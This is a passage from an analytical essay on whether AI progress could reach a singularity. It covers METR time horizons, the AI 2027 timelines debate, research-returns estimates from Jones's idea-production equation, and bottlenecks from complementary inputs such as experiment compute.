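METR cannot currently measure time horizons anywhere near infinite. Ord wrote in August 2026 that the longest tasks in METR's test take people 16 hours, and that METR says the current version can't be used to estimate longer horizons. Extending the test is slow and expensive because people have to do the tasks too. To check a one-year horizon directly, METR would need tasks that take skilled people about a year.

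### Doublings that each take 10% less time

Some forecasters expect time horizons to follow a curve with a blow-up date. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the total is

4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months

The series always ends after ten times the length of the first doubling. Cutting the reduction from 10% to 5% would double the wait.

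In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) used this curve to support *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years. They forecast when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. They began with an 80% horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. For the best model in METR's data, this was 15 minutes. They estimated that this horizon would take 4.5 months to double the first time, and each estimated the horizon that a superhuman coder would need.

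With *t* in months, the curve is

H = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.6)

This is hyperbolic growth with a feedback exponent of about 1.15. The table compares it with exponential growth from the same starting point and counts a year as 2,000 working hours.

| 80% horizon | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, METR's longest tasks | 27 months | 21 months |
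| 1.5 months, Jurkovic's requirement | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years, Lifland's requirement | 73 months | 37 months |
| Infinite | never | 45 months |

These figures leave out the faster research that Lifland and Jurkovic expected AI to bring, which their model added separately to every curve. Lifland gave the shrinking doublings a probability of 45% and Jurkovic 40%, with most of the rest on exponential growth. The model stopped using the curve once it reached the required horizon, so the infinity never entered the forecast, but the shrinking doublings still halved the wait for Lifland's requirement. The two curves are only six months apart at 16 hours, the limit of METR's tasks, and most of the difference between them is at horizons that nobody can yet measure.

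Their main conceptual reason was that, for people, two-month tasks don't seem much harder than one-month tasks, whereas two-day tasks seem considerably harder than one-day tasks. They admitted this might not hold for AI.

#### titotal's critique

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), a computational physicist who writes as titotal derived the formula behind the curve and objected to several of its properties. For 2030, the formula gives a complex number, which makes no sense as a length of time. The date when the curve becomes infinite doesn't depend on the starting horizon. If the horizon began at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the curve would reach ten working years only eight months later.

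If the starting growth rate is fixed, the blow-up date of any hyperbola depends on that rate and the exponent, not on the starting level. This insensitivity to the starting level is still a serious objection to a forecast, because a model that can barely do anything should be much further from superhuman coding than one that can do 15-minute tasks.

titotal then fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points, each with three adjustable numbers. In one of them, each doubling took about 8% less time than the last. The other was also super-exponential but had no blow-up date. Both matched the data closely. By 2030, the first gave an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months.

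titotal also doubted that an infinite horizon made sense. Taken literally, it would involve tasks that people could finish only if they had infinite time, and people could accomplish a great deal in a merely enormous amount of time.

#### The reply

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* rejected most of these criticisms but accepted that many different curves fit the data and conceded some errors. Fixing those errors and others found by another critic, along with some smaller changes, moved Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029.

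The reply to the objection about the starting horizon was that the doubling time should depend on how capable the models are, not on the date when the forecast begins, so a lower starting horizon should come with a longer first doubling. Under this rule, starting at 15 nanoseconds would make the first doubling last about 16 years and put the blow-up date about 163 years away. This answers the objection, but it assumes that doublings get easier in the same way at every horizon.

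Lifland judged from his coding experience that each doubling should take less effort than the last. Comparing tasks that take hours with tasks that take weeks, he estimated a reduction of about 7% per doubling. Comparing tasks that take weeks with tasks that take years, he estimated 30%. If the first doubling takes four months and the pace of research stays constant, the blow-up is 57 months away at 7% and 13 months away at 30%. He did not consider these estimates strong evidence, and for the new model he chose a median of 8%, which gives 50 months.

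In its reply, AI Futures Project defended infinite horizons by distinguishing a task's inherent difficulty from the time people need to do it. To have an infinite horizon, an AI only needs to succeed often enough at everything people can do, however long it takes them. It doesn't need to solve infinitely hard problems. AI Futures Project also quoted the statement in METR's paper that an infinite horizon "does not mean an arbitrarily capable AI".

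To show how this could happen, Lifland imagined human coders running at a hundred times normal speed. These coders could attempt a task a hundred times in the time an ordinary person needs for it. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success, and they could tell when they had succeeded, they would complete the task 87% of the time. But this gives an infinite horizon only if the attempts are independent and the chance per attempt doesn't keep falling as tasks get longer. He accepted that success might drop below 80% on extremely long tasks, which would make the horizon enormous but finite.

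#### An infinite horizon and a finite intelligence

In the later model, each doubling of the horizon takes less additional effective compute than the last, rather than less time, so the horizon becomes infinite at a finite amount of effective compute. Suppose that effective compute grows tenfold a year, that the first doubling takes four months, and that each doubling needs 8% fewer tenfold increases than the one before. The horizon would then become infinite once effective compute had grown about 15,000-fold.

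AI Futures Project does not expect other measures to become infinite when the horizon does. Its best guess is that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, rises by a constant amount with each tenfold increase in effective compute, so the index would still be finite at that point. In its model, the horizon does "eventually shoot to infinity", but the intelligence explosion levels off at the limits of intelligence. In Ord's terms, this makes the infinite horizon a coordinate singularity.

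The new model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, mainly because of a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before then, rather than a changed view of infinite horizons.

### Choosing the curve that is about to peak

Chislenko suspected that people choose their measures badly. In the 1998 discussion, he recalled that observers had first worried about the population explosion, which followed a hyperbolic "law" for a while. When population growth slowed, they plotted energy consumption, then expansion into space, then computer memory and speed. He thought people naturally pay most attention to whatever is about to peak, because it is the hottest current trend. He and his son had once calculated when the boy would be as tall as an average giraffe if he kept doubling his height every five years.

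He picked his few examples in hindsight, and he still expected periods of increasingly fast growth in many areas. But the bias he described is real. If we choose a measure because it has recently grown fastest, its record will tend to overstate its future growth. Choosing the measure before looking at the growth curves would avoid this.

Chollet (2012) argued in *The Singularity is not coming* that patent counts reflect how many people work in a field rather than how fast it advances. He thought that science, judged by its effect on our understanding, progresses roughly linearly even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially. In his view, physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the previous fifty years, and perhaps slightly less. He wrote that computers had become a million times faster since 1960, while the available algorithms were only a few times better.

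This is hard to test because understanding has no unit. If people judge the importance of discoveries on a logarithmic scale, like Elo ratings in chess, every tenfold improvement will feel like the same step, and exponential progress will feel linear. Chollet's impression could then be accurate even if growth is exponential on some other reasonable scale.

He supported his view with a simulation. A new field contains 100 possible discoveries, each of which has a random impact and takes a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one after another, and each spends the same amount of effort on the discoveries that offer the most impact. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher achieved an impact of 801, the second 310 and the third 246.

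Chollet's numbers are much closer to a square-root law, in which four times the total effort yields twice the total impact, than to the exponential decline he described. An exponential decline that starts with 801 and 310 would continue with 120. With required effort and impact both spread evenly at random, as he assumed, the square-root law holds until the researchers have found about two-thirds of the field's total impact. Until then, an exponentially growing number of researchers would produce exponential progress, at half the growth rate. The simulation therefore does not support his claim that exponentially growing resources yield linear progress.

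He applied the exponential decline to a self-improving AI. If each discovery about intelligence brings a fixed fraction of the gain from the one before, the total gain is finite and the AI stagnates, however quickly it works. This conclusion follows from the assumed decline, for which he admitted he had no data. He later added a note saying that a 2018 article by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen provided data for the idea that science progresses linearly. Whether a self-improving AI would stagnate depends on how quickly discoveries get harder to make, which researchers have tried to measure for particular technologies.

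## Whether further improvements get harder to find

Economists have a standard equation for progress in a field where discoveries get harder to make. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to explain the productivity of whole economies, and researchers now apply it to single technologies, including AI software:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

*A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers, and δ sets how productive each of them is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work or getting in one another's way. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as *A* rises. If β is 0.4, each doubling of *A* cuts its growth rate by about a quarter if the number of researchers stays the same.

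If the number of researchers is fixed and β is above zero, technology grows more slowly than exponentially, so a field has to keep adding researchers to keep its growth rate steady. If their number grows exponentially, *A* eventually doubles λ/β times for every doubling of research effort. The ratio λ/β is the field's *research returns*. With returns of 2, a field that doubles its effort every ten years doubles its technology every five.

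### When AI does the research

A better program does not create more human researchers, at least not quickly, but it can create more AI researchers. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI, meaning how much research work it does per unit of computing, and let *C* be the amount of computing that developers devote to research. If AI does all the work, then L = CA. Ord puts this into Jones's equation and gets

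dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

When *C* is fixed, this is the power-law equation from earlier, with a feedback exponent of p = 1 + λ − β. The exponent is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, that is, when research returns are above 1. Some papers use *r* for the exponent and others use it for research returns, so the two are easy to confuse.

Ideas can therefore get steadily harder to find while progress still accelerates towards a blow-up date, provided AI labour grows fast enough to make up for the scarcity. Suppose λ is 0.6 and efficiency takes a year to double the first time. That doubling also doubles AI labour, which on its own would speed up growth by a factor of about 1.5. If β is 0.4, scarcer ideas slow growth by a factor of 1.3, so the next doubling takes a little less than a year. If β is 0.9, they slow it by a factor of 1.9, and the next doubling takes more than a year.

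| | β = 0.4 | β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Research returns (λ/β) | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Feedback exponent (*p*) | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Time for the second doubling | 0.87 years | 1.23 years |
| Time for ten doublings | 5.8 years | 30 years |
| Time for twenty doublings | 7.2 years | 273 years |
| Time for infinitely many | 7.7 years | no finite time |

Even in the right-hand column, efficiency eventually passes every finite level. Ord notes that this is a by-product of the power law, in which diminishing returns can slow growth but never stop it. A real field might run out of improvements.

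The speed of an explosion would depend on more than research returns. Returns of 1.5 could also come from a λ of 0.15 and a β of 0.1. With those values, the feedback exponent is only 1.05, and the infinitely many doublings take about 29 years instead of 7.7.

The outcome also depends on how developers use the extra efficiency. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky remarked that making minds faster does not scale in the same way as adding more of them, since a crowd of researchers cannot do in one year what a small group does in a century. In Jones's equation, a λ below 1 represents this penalty for working in parallel. If developers use the efficiency to run the same AI researchers faster instead of adding copies, they avoid the penalty and the exponent becomes 2 − β. With a β of 0.9, the exponent is 1.1, so the slow case in the table becomes explosive. But this works only if everything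 else in the research, including the experiments, speeds up as much as the thinking.

### The effort behind Moore's law

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that self-improvement would slow down, using evidence from computer chips. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues reported in 2020 that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, continued only because the industry put in far more research effort.

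In Jones's equation, these figures support the possibility of an explosion, even though research effort rose eighteen-fold. If transistor counts doubled every two years, they doubled about 21 times over those 43 years, while effort doubled only about four times. Research returns were therefore around 5, far above the threshold of 1.

By the same figures, this decline would have delayed Yudkowsky's halving series only slightly. His series assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of work. With a λ of 1 and a β of 0.2, each doubling takes 57% as long as the one before, instead of 50%, and the series reaches infinity after 4.7 years instead of 4. Both versions assume that chip research needs only thinking. Bloom and colleagues measured effort by dividing research spending by researchers' wages, so their figure includes spending on equipment, which faster thinking would not supply.

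Thorstad gives two more examples. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. In developed countries, spending on agricultural research rose by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. It is hard to calculate research returns from the drug figures because they count new drugs instead of measuring a growth rate.

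The fields with good data may not be typical either. Bloom and colleagues said they could report only cases where they could match an output to the research behind it. They wanted to include the falling price of light, but it depended on research into electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they did not know how to add it all up.

### Estimates for software

Estimates are lower for software, which can be improved without building factories. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, studied Stockfish, a chess program that volunteers and developers updated frequently between 2013 and 2024. They measured its efficiency by how much less computing a new version needed to play as well as an old one. Because efficiency fluctuated slightly and made one big jump in 2020, when Stockfish adopted neural networks, they fitted versions of Jones's equation that allow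 for randomness. They estimated research returns at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This puts chess software slightly below the threshold of 1, but the estimate is uncertain enough that returns could be above it.

Erdil and colleagues acknowledge the weaknesses of such estimates. It is unclear whether the research effort behind a chess program includes only the people who work on the leading programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. In a new field, the narrow count often grows much faster because it starts from a lower base, and this makes the returns look lower. In many cases, no measure of effort fits the data significantly better than the assumption that effort makes no difference. That assumption is absurd, so the data are often too poor to estimate λ precisely.

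*GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effect on the economy, infers returns of about 1.25 across several kinds of software from the work of Erdil and colleagues. It derives a β of 0.32 from that figure and a λ of 0.4. In the simple loop above, these values give a feedback exponent of 1.08, and growth that began at 70% a year would become infinite after about 18 years. But GATE allows for roughly a tenfold range in β. If that range is centred on 0.32, research returns could be from 0.4 to 4.

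The newest estimate is in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). Most earlier work measured how much computing it takes to train a model. Tadepalli focuses on how much it takes to run one, since that determines how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can support. The estimate is based mainly on the fall in the computing needed to reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. Other researchers inferred this fall from the prices of openly available models. Their data cover few models over a short period, so Tadepalli combines them with three estimates based on training.

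Combined efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year, while staff numbers at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale, these growth rates are 0.92 and 0.86, and dividing the first by the second gives research returns of 1.07.

Tadepalli also collects earlier results. Eth and Davidson (2025) compared the doubling times of efficiency in various fields with the growth of research inputs. Davidson and Houlden (2025) studied computer vision, while Ho and Whitfill (2025) studied computer vision and language models. Tadepalli calculated the range for chess from the standard error.

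| Source | Field | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | various | none | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only one row has a range that lies clearly above 1 throughout. These results make an explosion in software efficiency quite possible, but not a safe prediction. If the returns are 1.07, the explosion would also be slow. With a β of 0.5, the feedback exponent is 1.035, and growth that starts at 2.5-fold a year takes 31 years to reach the blow-up date.

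### When AI can do only some of the work

The substitution L = CA assumes that AI does all the research and that enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli objects that enough first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

In Tadepalli's own model, research consists of many tasks, some of which only humans can do. AI progress makes AI more efficient at the tasks it can already do and enables it to do new ones. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans limit the pace of research. If AI only becomes able to do more tasks, the same chips have to cover more work, and the amount of AI labour does not increase. Growth therefore becomes infinite in finite time only if both kinds of progress are fast enough. AI does not have to take over every task in the model, as long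 as the share left to humans keeps shrinking quickly.

There is no public list of AI research tasks from which to measure that share. Anthropic sorted its own model research into 378 categories and rated how far AI had automated each, but published only totals. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons instead. If the lengths of research tasks follow the same pattern as those of METR's longer test tasks, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still requires humans. The returns on this side come to 3.45 (range 0.60 to 8.22), so efficiency is probably the tighter constraint.

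Tadepalli then drew 200,000 random combinations of input values from their ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges reflect noisy data about the past. The exercise is more useful for identifying what to measure. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of the draws with the slowest growth in efficiency, but it occurred in 85% of the fifth with the fastest growth.

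### How far the estimates reach

Much of the disagreement is about what to count. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) measures research effort as an average of the growth in human researchers, in computing for experiments and in computing that runs AI researchers, weighted by how much developers spend on each. If staff grows 2.4-fold a year, computing for research grows fourfold, and developers spend equally on both, Tadepalli's 1.07 drops to about 0.8. But the paper also cites an estimate that efficiency across all AI software grows tenfold a year, and dividing that by the growth in staff gives returns of 2.7. Reasonable choices can therefore put returns above or below 1.

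*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that the estimates are probably biased upward. Computing power grew rapidly during the years they cover, and some of the apparent progress in software may have come from the extra computing or been possible only because of it. If computing power stopped growing, returns would be lower. But most estimates leave out better tools for AI agents and improvements made after the first stage of training, so the true figure could be higher. If experiments need computing power that more thinking cannot replace, the condition for an explosion becomes much stricter, as *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows.

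All of these estimates treat λ and β as constants, an assumption that matters most, and is least safe, during an explosion. At 2.5-fold a year, it would take 15 years to collect data on a millionfold improvement in efficiency, while an explosion might cover the same range in far less time. Human researchers also did most of the work behind the existing data. Thousands of copies of one AI model might share results better than people do, or they might all have the same ideas, and either would change λ. A measured ratio of 1.2 is therefore some evidence about the first few doublings after AI takes over the research, but very weak evidence about the twentieth. A literally infinite rate of progress would require favourable returns at every later doubling too.

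### Would a smarter machine be a proportionally better designer?

Philosophers argued about returns before these estimates existed, mostly about intelligence rather than efficiency. David Chalmers proposed the *proportionality thesis* in 2010. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) quotes his 2012 wording, in which an increase of δ in intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems that a system can design. Under this thesis, if one machine can design another that is 10% more intelligent, that successor can design one that is 10% more intelligent again, and so on.

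This is weaker than it may seem, because constant percentage gains produce only exponential growth unless the rounds also get shorter.

Chalmers thought that the gains might exceed 10%. He gave the example of Alan Turing, whom he considered only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet who designed a computer when the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad answers that a single example from the beginning of computing cannot show what happens after many rounds of improvement, especially since the easiest discoveries were still available to Turing. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer, so the example is about design ability, not general intelligence. Turing's advantage in design may also not have been small, and his machines may not have been able to design anything.

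These are good objections. Chalmers's example shows that a small difference between designers can sometimes have a large effect, but it gives no reason to expect the same percentage gain every time.

In the 1998 discussion of Vinge's ideas, Hanson had already identified the key assumption, that each improvement is as hard as the last. He described people who imagine an engineer repeatedly redesigning itself to be 1% smarter and who take this assumption for granted. Suppose the first step takes a year. If every later step requires the same amount of work, the engineer finishes each one 1% faster than the last, and infinitely many steps take 101 years in total. If each step is also 1% harder than the last, every step takes a year, and growth is exponential. If each is 2% harder, the steps take longer and longer.

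Hanson thought that improvements would get harder to find, because people make the easiest ones first. Students learn how to learn, but schools teach the most valuable ideas first, and the benefit of further schooling eventually declines. Factory workers also improve more slowly as they gain experience. For decades, computers had made engineers more capable without accelerating Moore's law, because the design tasks got harder at the same time.

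His examples make it plausible that difficulty rises, but they do not show that it rises faster than ability would in a self-improving machine. A student who learns to study better does not get a faster brain. The engineers are a closer comparison, and Yudkowsky discussed a similar case in 2008.

### Using computers and running on them

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky disputed the claim that Moore's law is already self-reinforcing because chip engineers use computers. He doubted that old computers would slow human engineers much, and guessed that computers from ten years in the future would bring the next generation of chips forward by only about a month. But if the engineers were programs, chips from six doublings ahead would make them work 64 times as fast. We can therefore learn little from the weak feedback of the past about what strong feedback would do.

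Yudkowsky argued that the historical record fits two descriptions equally well. Chips may improve exponentially with calendar time, or with the time researchers spend thinking and building. Because human brains run at a constant speed, the two descriptions would give different predictions only if researchers sped up. He found the second more plausible as an account of cause and effect.

This would also make an obstacle look shorter from outside. Suppose chips stop improving until researchers have put in ten more years of work. At 64 times human speed, they would finish that work in about eight weeks.

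In the comments, Hanson called the model extremely stark and complained that it left out the usual ingredients of even the simplest growth models. Yudkowsky agreed that the scenario was unrealistic and that most AIs would not take off. He wrote that a system could remain stuck for a billion years if its improvements stopped making it better at finding new ones.

Yudkowsky is right about the difference between using computers and running on them. But Bloom and colleagues later found that the research effort behind the record he relied on had risen eighteen-fold, so he should have assumed that each doubling takes more thinking than the last. In the corrected halving series, this delays the blow-up but does not prevent it.

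### The argument from chess

The computer scientist Ed Felten wrote in 2018 that he knew of no theoretical basis for expecting machine intelligence to become literally infinite, and that almost nothing in nature or human life grows faster than exponentially. His post, *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, was the first of his posts on the subject for the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. In the comments, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that human population had grown faster than exponentially over the long run, with its growth rate rising from 0.001% a year to 1%.

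Felten made his main argument in his next post for Princeton CITP. Chess programs' Elo ratings rose in an almost straight line for over thirty years, although both the computers and the algorithms improved exponentially. If designing machines is like playing chess, exponentially more intelligence brings only linear gains in design ability. The rate of progress would then be proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, and intelligence at time *T* would grow roughly as *T* log *T*, barely faster than a straight line. Complexity theory, a field Felten knows well, studies how much more a program can achieve with more computing, and he found such diminishing returns very plausible for machine design. He concluded that anyone who predicts an explosion has to explain why machine design would be different.

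Chess is weaker evidence against an explosion than it looks. Elo ratings are logarithmic, so the straight line comes partly from the choice of scale. The feedback loop depends on how soon the next improvement arrives, which a rating does not measure. The Stockfish study also covers chess but measures efficiency, and its estimated returns of 0.83 imply much faster growth than Felten's formula. With those returns and a λ of 0.6, a program in a loop would improve roughly as the eighth power of time. That is still slower than exponential growth, so chess counts against an explosion, but only narrowly.

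Yudkowsky had considered the same possibility in 2013 under the name "intelligence fizzle". If the gain from research is the logarithm of the work put in, an AI that does 1,000 units of work gains 6.91 units, and adding those to its work raises the next gain by only about 0.1%. He contrasted a fizzle with a full intelligence explosion and with an "intelligence combustion", in which the world economy gradually speeds up.

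To illustrate the difference, he described the first nuclear reactor, in which each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones. The reaction doubled every two minutes because it depended on a small share of neutrons that appeared with a delay. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to reach the same average, it would have doubled every tenth of a second, because each round would have been shorter with the same return.

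Yudkowsky cited human evolution as evidence that returns on intelligence do not collapse. Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so he argued that substantial gains in thinking ability did not require exponentially more effort. He admitted that this was "incredibly oversimplified". The argument compares only two steps, which nobody can place on a common scale of intelligence, and improvements that came easily through evolution may be hard for engineers. He also recognised a selection effect, since we would not be here to discuss the question if our lineage had stalled. The argument gives some reason to doubt that returns vanish just above the ape level, but almost none to expect them to stay high far above the human level. Yudkowsky presented the size of the returns as an open problem.

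### Thorstad's case for doubt

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easy fish are caught first and each further catch takes longer. He argues that ideas become scarce because of the nature of the problem, whoever works on it, so replacing people with machines cannot remove the scarcity. Even a small decline in research productivity would become very large over many rounds of self-improvement.

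The first part of this is convincing, but the last step ignores that the researchers' output also compounds. In the earlier example with a β of 0.4, with a constant workforce, growth would slow by a factor of 256 after twenty doublings of efficiency. But the AI workforce is by then a million times larger, which speeds up growth by a factor of 4,096 even after allowing for duplication, so growth is 16 times as fast as at the start. Thorstad would need to show that β exceeds λ, and his evidence about chips suggests the reverse.

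Thorstad's stronger argument is that large increases in computing power bring much smaller gains in intelligence. The number of transistors on the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and he doubts that anyone would call today's computers 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, in which exponentially more computing brought only linear gains in performance. The choice of scale for measuring performance matters here, as it does in chess, and efficiency could explode even if intelligence did not grow in proportion to computing power. But the result might then be an enormous supply of AI labour rather than the vastly superior intelligence he set out to question.

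Thorstad applies the same standard to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom calculates a system's rate of improvement by dividing the effort put into improving it by its *recalcitrance*, the effort needed for each unit of improvement. In one of his models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite after 18 months. If effort is proportional to intelligence, constant recalcitrance produces only exponential growth, so intelligence can become infinite in finite time only if recalcitrance keeps falling.

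Bostrom suggests that engineers could quickly simplify the first computer emulation of a human brain, or train an AI on a much larger library. Thorstad accepts that such improvements are plausible but says they look like one-off gains. Bostrom concedes that improvements to brain emulations might soon run into diminishing returns.

Thorstad's demand for strong evidence is fair when someone confidently predicts many rounds of accelerating growth. Most estimates of research returns for AI software appeared after his paper, and they don't justify confidence either that growth will keep accelerating or that it will fizzle out. Thorstad notes that some advocates set their minimum at machines a hundred to a thousand times as intelligent as people. If we measure efficiency instead, a thousandfold gain is ten doublings, which took 5.8 years in the explosive example and 30 years in the one with returns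 of 0.67. Returns below 1 would rule out growth becoming infinite at a finite date, but a thousandfold improvement could still happen within one human career.

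## Inputs that faster thinking does not supply

Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which people spend 90 thinking and 10 waiting for equipment to finish. If the thinking becomes instantaneous, the project takes 10 days. It is ten times as fast, and no further improvement in thinking can speed it up.

Yudkowsky's halving series no longer reaches infinity if 10% of the first doubling time is fixed. Suppose that building the new computer takes about ten weeks of the first two-year doubling, and that this part never gets shorter. The second doubling then takes 1.1 years instead of one, and the third takes 0.65 years instead of half a year. By the end of year four, the computers are eight times as fast as at the start. Later doublings shrink towards the ten-week minimum, and growth approaches an ordinary exponential of about 32-fold a year.

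The philosopher Max More made a similar objection to Vinge in 1998, in the discussion that Hanson organised. He argued that superhuman minds would still have to wait for experiments, however fast they thought. To a mind a million times as fast as ours, a one-week experiment would seem to last 19,000 years. But that mind would also have thousands of years of thinking time to choose the experiment, and a better choice might make many other experiments unnecessary. How much this helps depends on the field. Faster thinking cannot shorten a medical trial that has to follow patients for five years, but a researcher testing a new way of training AI may learn enough from a much smaller and quicker run.

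According to the economist Benjamin Jones (2025), how much AI speeds up a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. The ten days of waiting in the 100-day project are the strongest kind of bottleneck, because no amount of thinking can replace any of them.

### How well one input replaces another

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. If one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, cost-minimizing buyers use about σ% more of it relative to the other. Inputs are called *substitutes* if σ is above 1 and *complements* if it is below 1. If σ is zero, buyers use the two in a fixed proportion, as with left and right shoes.

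A standard formula for research effort, *F*, combines thinking, *L*, with everything else research needs, *K*:

F = [wL^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − w)K^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight *w* measures how important thinking is at the start. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes L^w K^(1−w). *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses this version with *w* = 0.7, because labour accounts for about 70% of research spending in American data. The next table uses the same weight and keeps the other inputs fixed.

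| Elasticity σ | Effort with 10 times the thinking | With 1,000 times | With a million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 4.7 | 69 | 1,300 | about 51,000 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 126 | 15,800 | none |
| 2 | 6.3 | 503 | 490,000 | none |

The 100-day project follows the same formula with an elasticity of 0.5 and a weight of 0.9. Any elasticity below 1 puts a ceiling on research effort, but the ceiling can be very high. With an elasticity of 0.9, a million times as much thinking gives 1,300 times the research effort. The rows for 0.9 and 1 are similar for small increases in thinking. Ten times as much gives 4.7 times the research effort at 0.9 and 5.0 times at 1.

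In the previous section's explosive example, λ was 0.6, β was 0.4 and the feedback exponent was 1.2, assuming that AI labour was the only input. If AI labour instead has a weight of 0.7 and computing power stays fixed, the exponent starts at only 1.02. The elasticity, σ, doesn't affect that starting value, but it does affect later growth. By the time software is a thousand times as efficient, its growth rate is 13% of the initial rate if σ is 0.5, 80% if it is 0.9, 115% if it is 1, and 264% if it is 2. Of these four cases, growth becomes infinite at a finite date only when σ is 1 or 2. If σ is 1 and the first doubling takes a year, that date is still about 73 years away, compared with 7.7 years when AI labour was the only input.

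### When the slowest task sets the pace

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to whole economies in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In their model, output depends on many tasks, and doing more of one task does little to make up for doing less of another. Machines do some tasks and people do the rest. As machines get cheap and plentiful, the tasks left to people hold back growth, even if they are only a small part of the total.

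Automation still helps, because the same number of people can concentrate on fewer tasks. With an elasticity of 0.5 and plentiful machines, halving the number of tasks left to people quadruples output. If machines took over 10% of the remaining tasks every year, the economy would grow by about 23% a year. This growth would be extraordinarily fast, but its rate would be constant. The rate would keep rising only if machines took over a larger percentage of the remaining tasks each year.

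The result changes when machines do all the work of production, including building more machines. Doubling the level of technology then doubles how fast their number grows. If technology improves exponentially, the economy's growth rate rises without limit, but output stays finite at every date. For output to become infinite at a finite date, the machines must also improve technology. If they do all the research and their number rises in step with technology, this is the loop from the previous section. When λ is 1, growth is singular whenever β is below 1.

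If the elasticity is exactly 1, growth can reach a singularity without full automation. Suppose that machines have a weight of one third in production, and that each doubling of technology would halve its growth rate if research effort stayed the same. By the formula that Aghion and his co-authors derive for this case, growth reaches a singularity if machines have a weight of more than two thirds in research. If the elasticity is even slightly below 1, a single essential task that machines cannot do prevents a singularity, though the ceiling may be as remote as in the table above.

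William Nordhaus looked for signs of such an explosion in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). His reasoning also depends on substitution. As computing gets cheaper, businesses use more of it, but its share of their spending rises only if it replaces other inputs well. An approaching singularity should therefore be visible in economic data beforehand, with capital taking a growing share of income, computers and software making up a growing share of capital, and productivity growth speeding up.

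Nordhaus concluded from American data that the singularity was not near. Some of the shares were moving in the direction expected before a singularity, but slowly, and productivity growth was not accelerating. Decades of rapidly falling computer prices had not set off explosive growth. But his data end before the arrival of coding agents, AI systems that write and test programs largely on their own, so they are much weaker evidence about what would happen if AI made research cheap as well as calculation.

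### Do AI researchers run out of experiments?

AI research needs computing power to test ideas as well as people or programs to think of them. If the two are complements, a company with a fixed stock of chips could employ millions of AI researchers and still have most of them waiting to run experiments.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu worked out what this means for an explosion in software alone, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They assume that AI can replace human researchers completely and that the stock of chips stays fixed. The condition for singular growth then depends on the elasticity between computing power and thinking:

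| Elasticity | Condition for singular growth | With λ = 0.6 and a weight of 0.7 on thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | β < λ | β below 0.6 |
| Exactly 1 | β < *w*λ | β below 0.42 |
| Below 1 | β < 0 | improvements must get easier to find |

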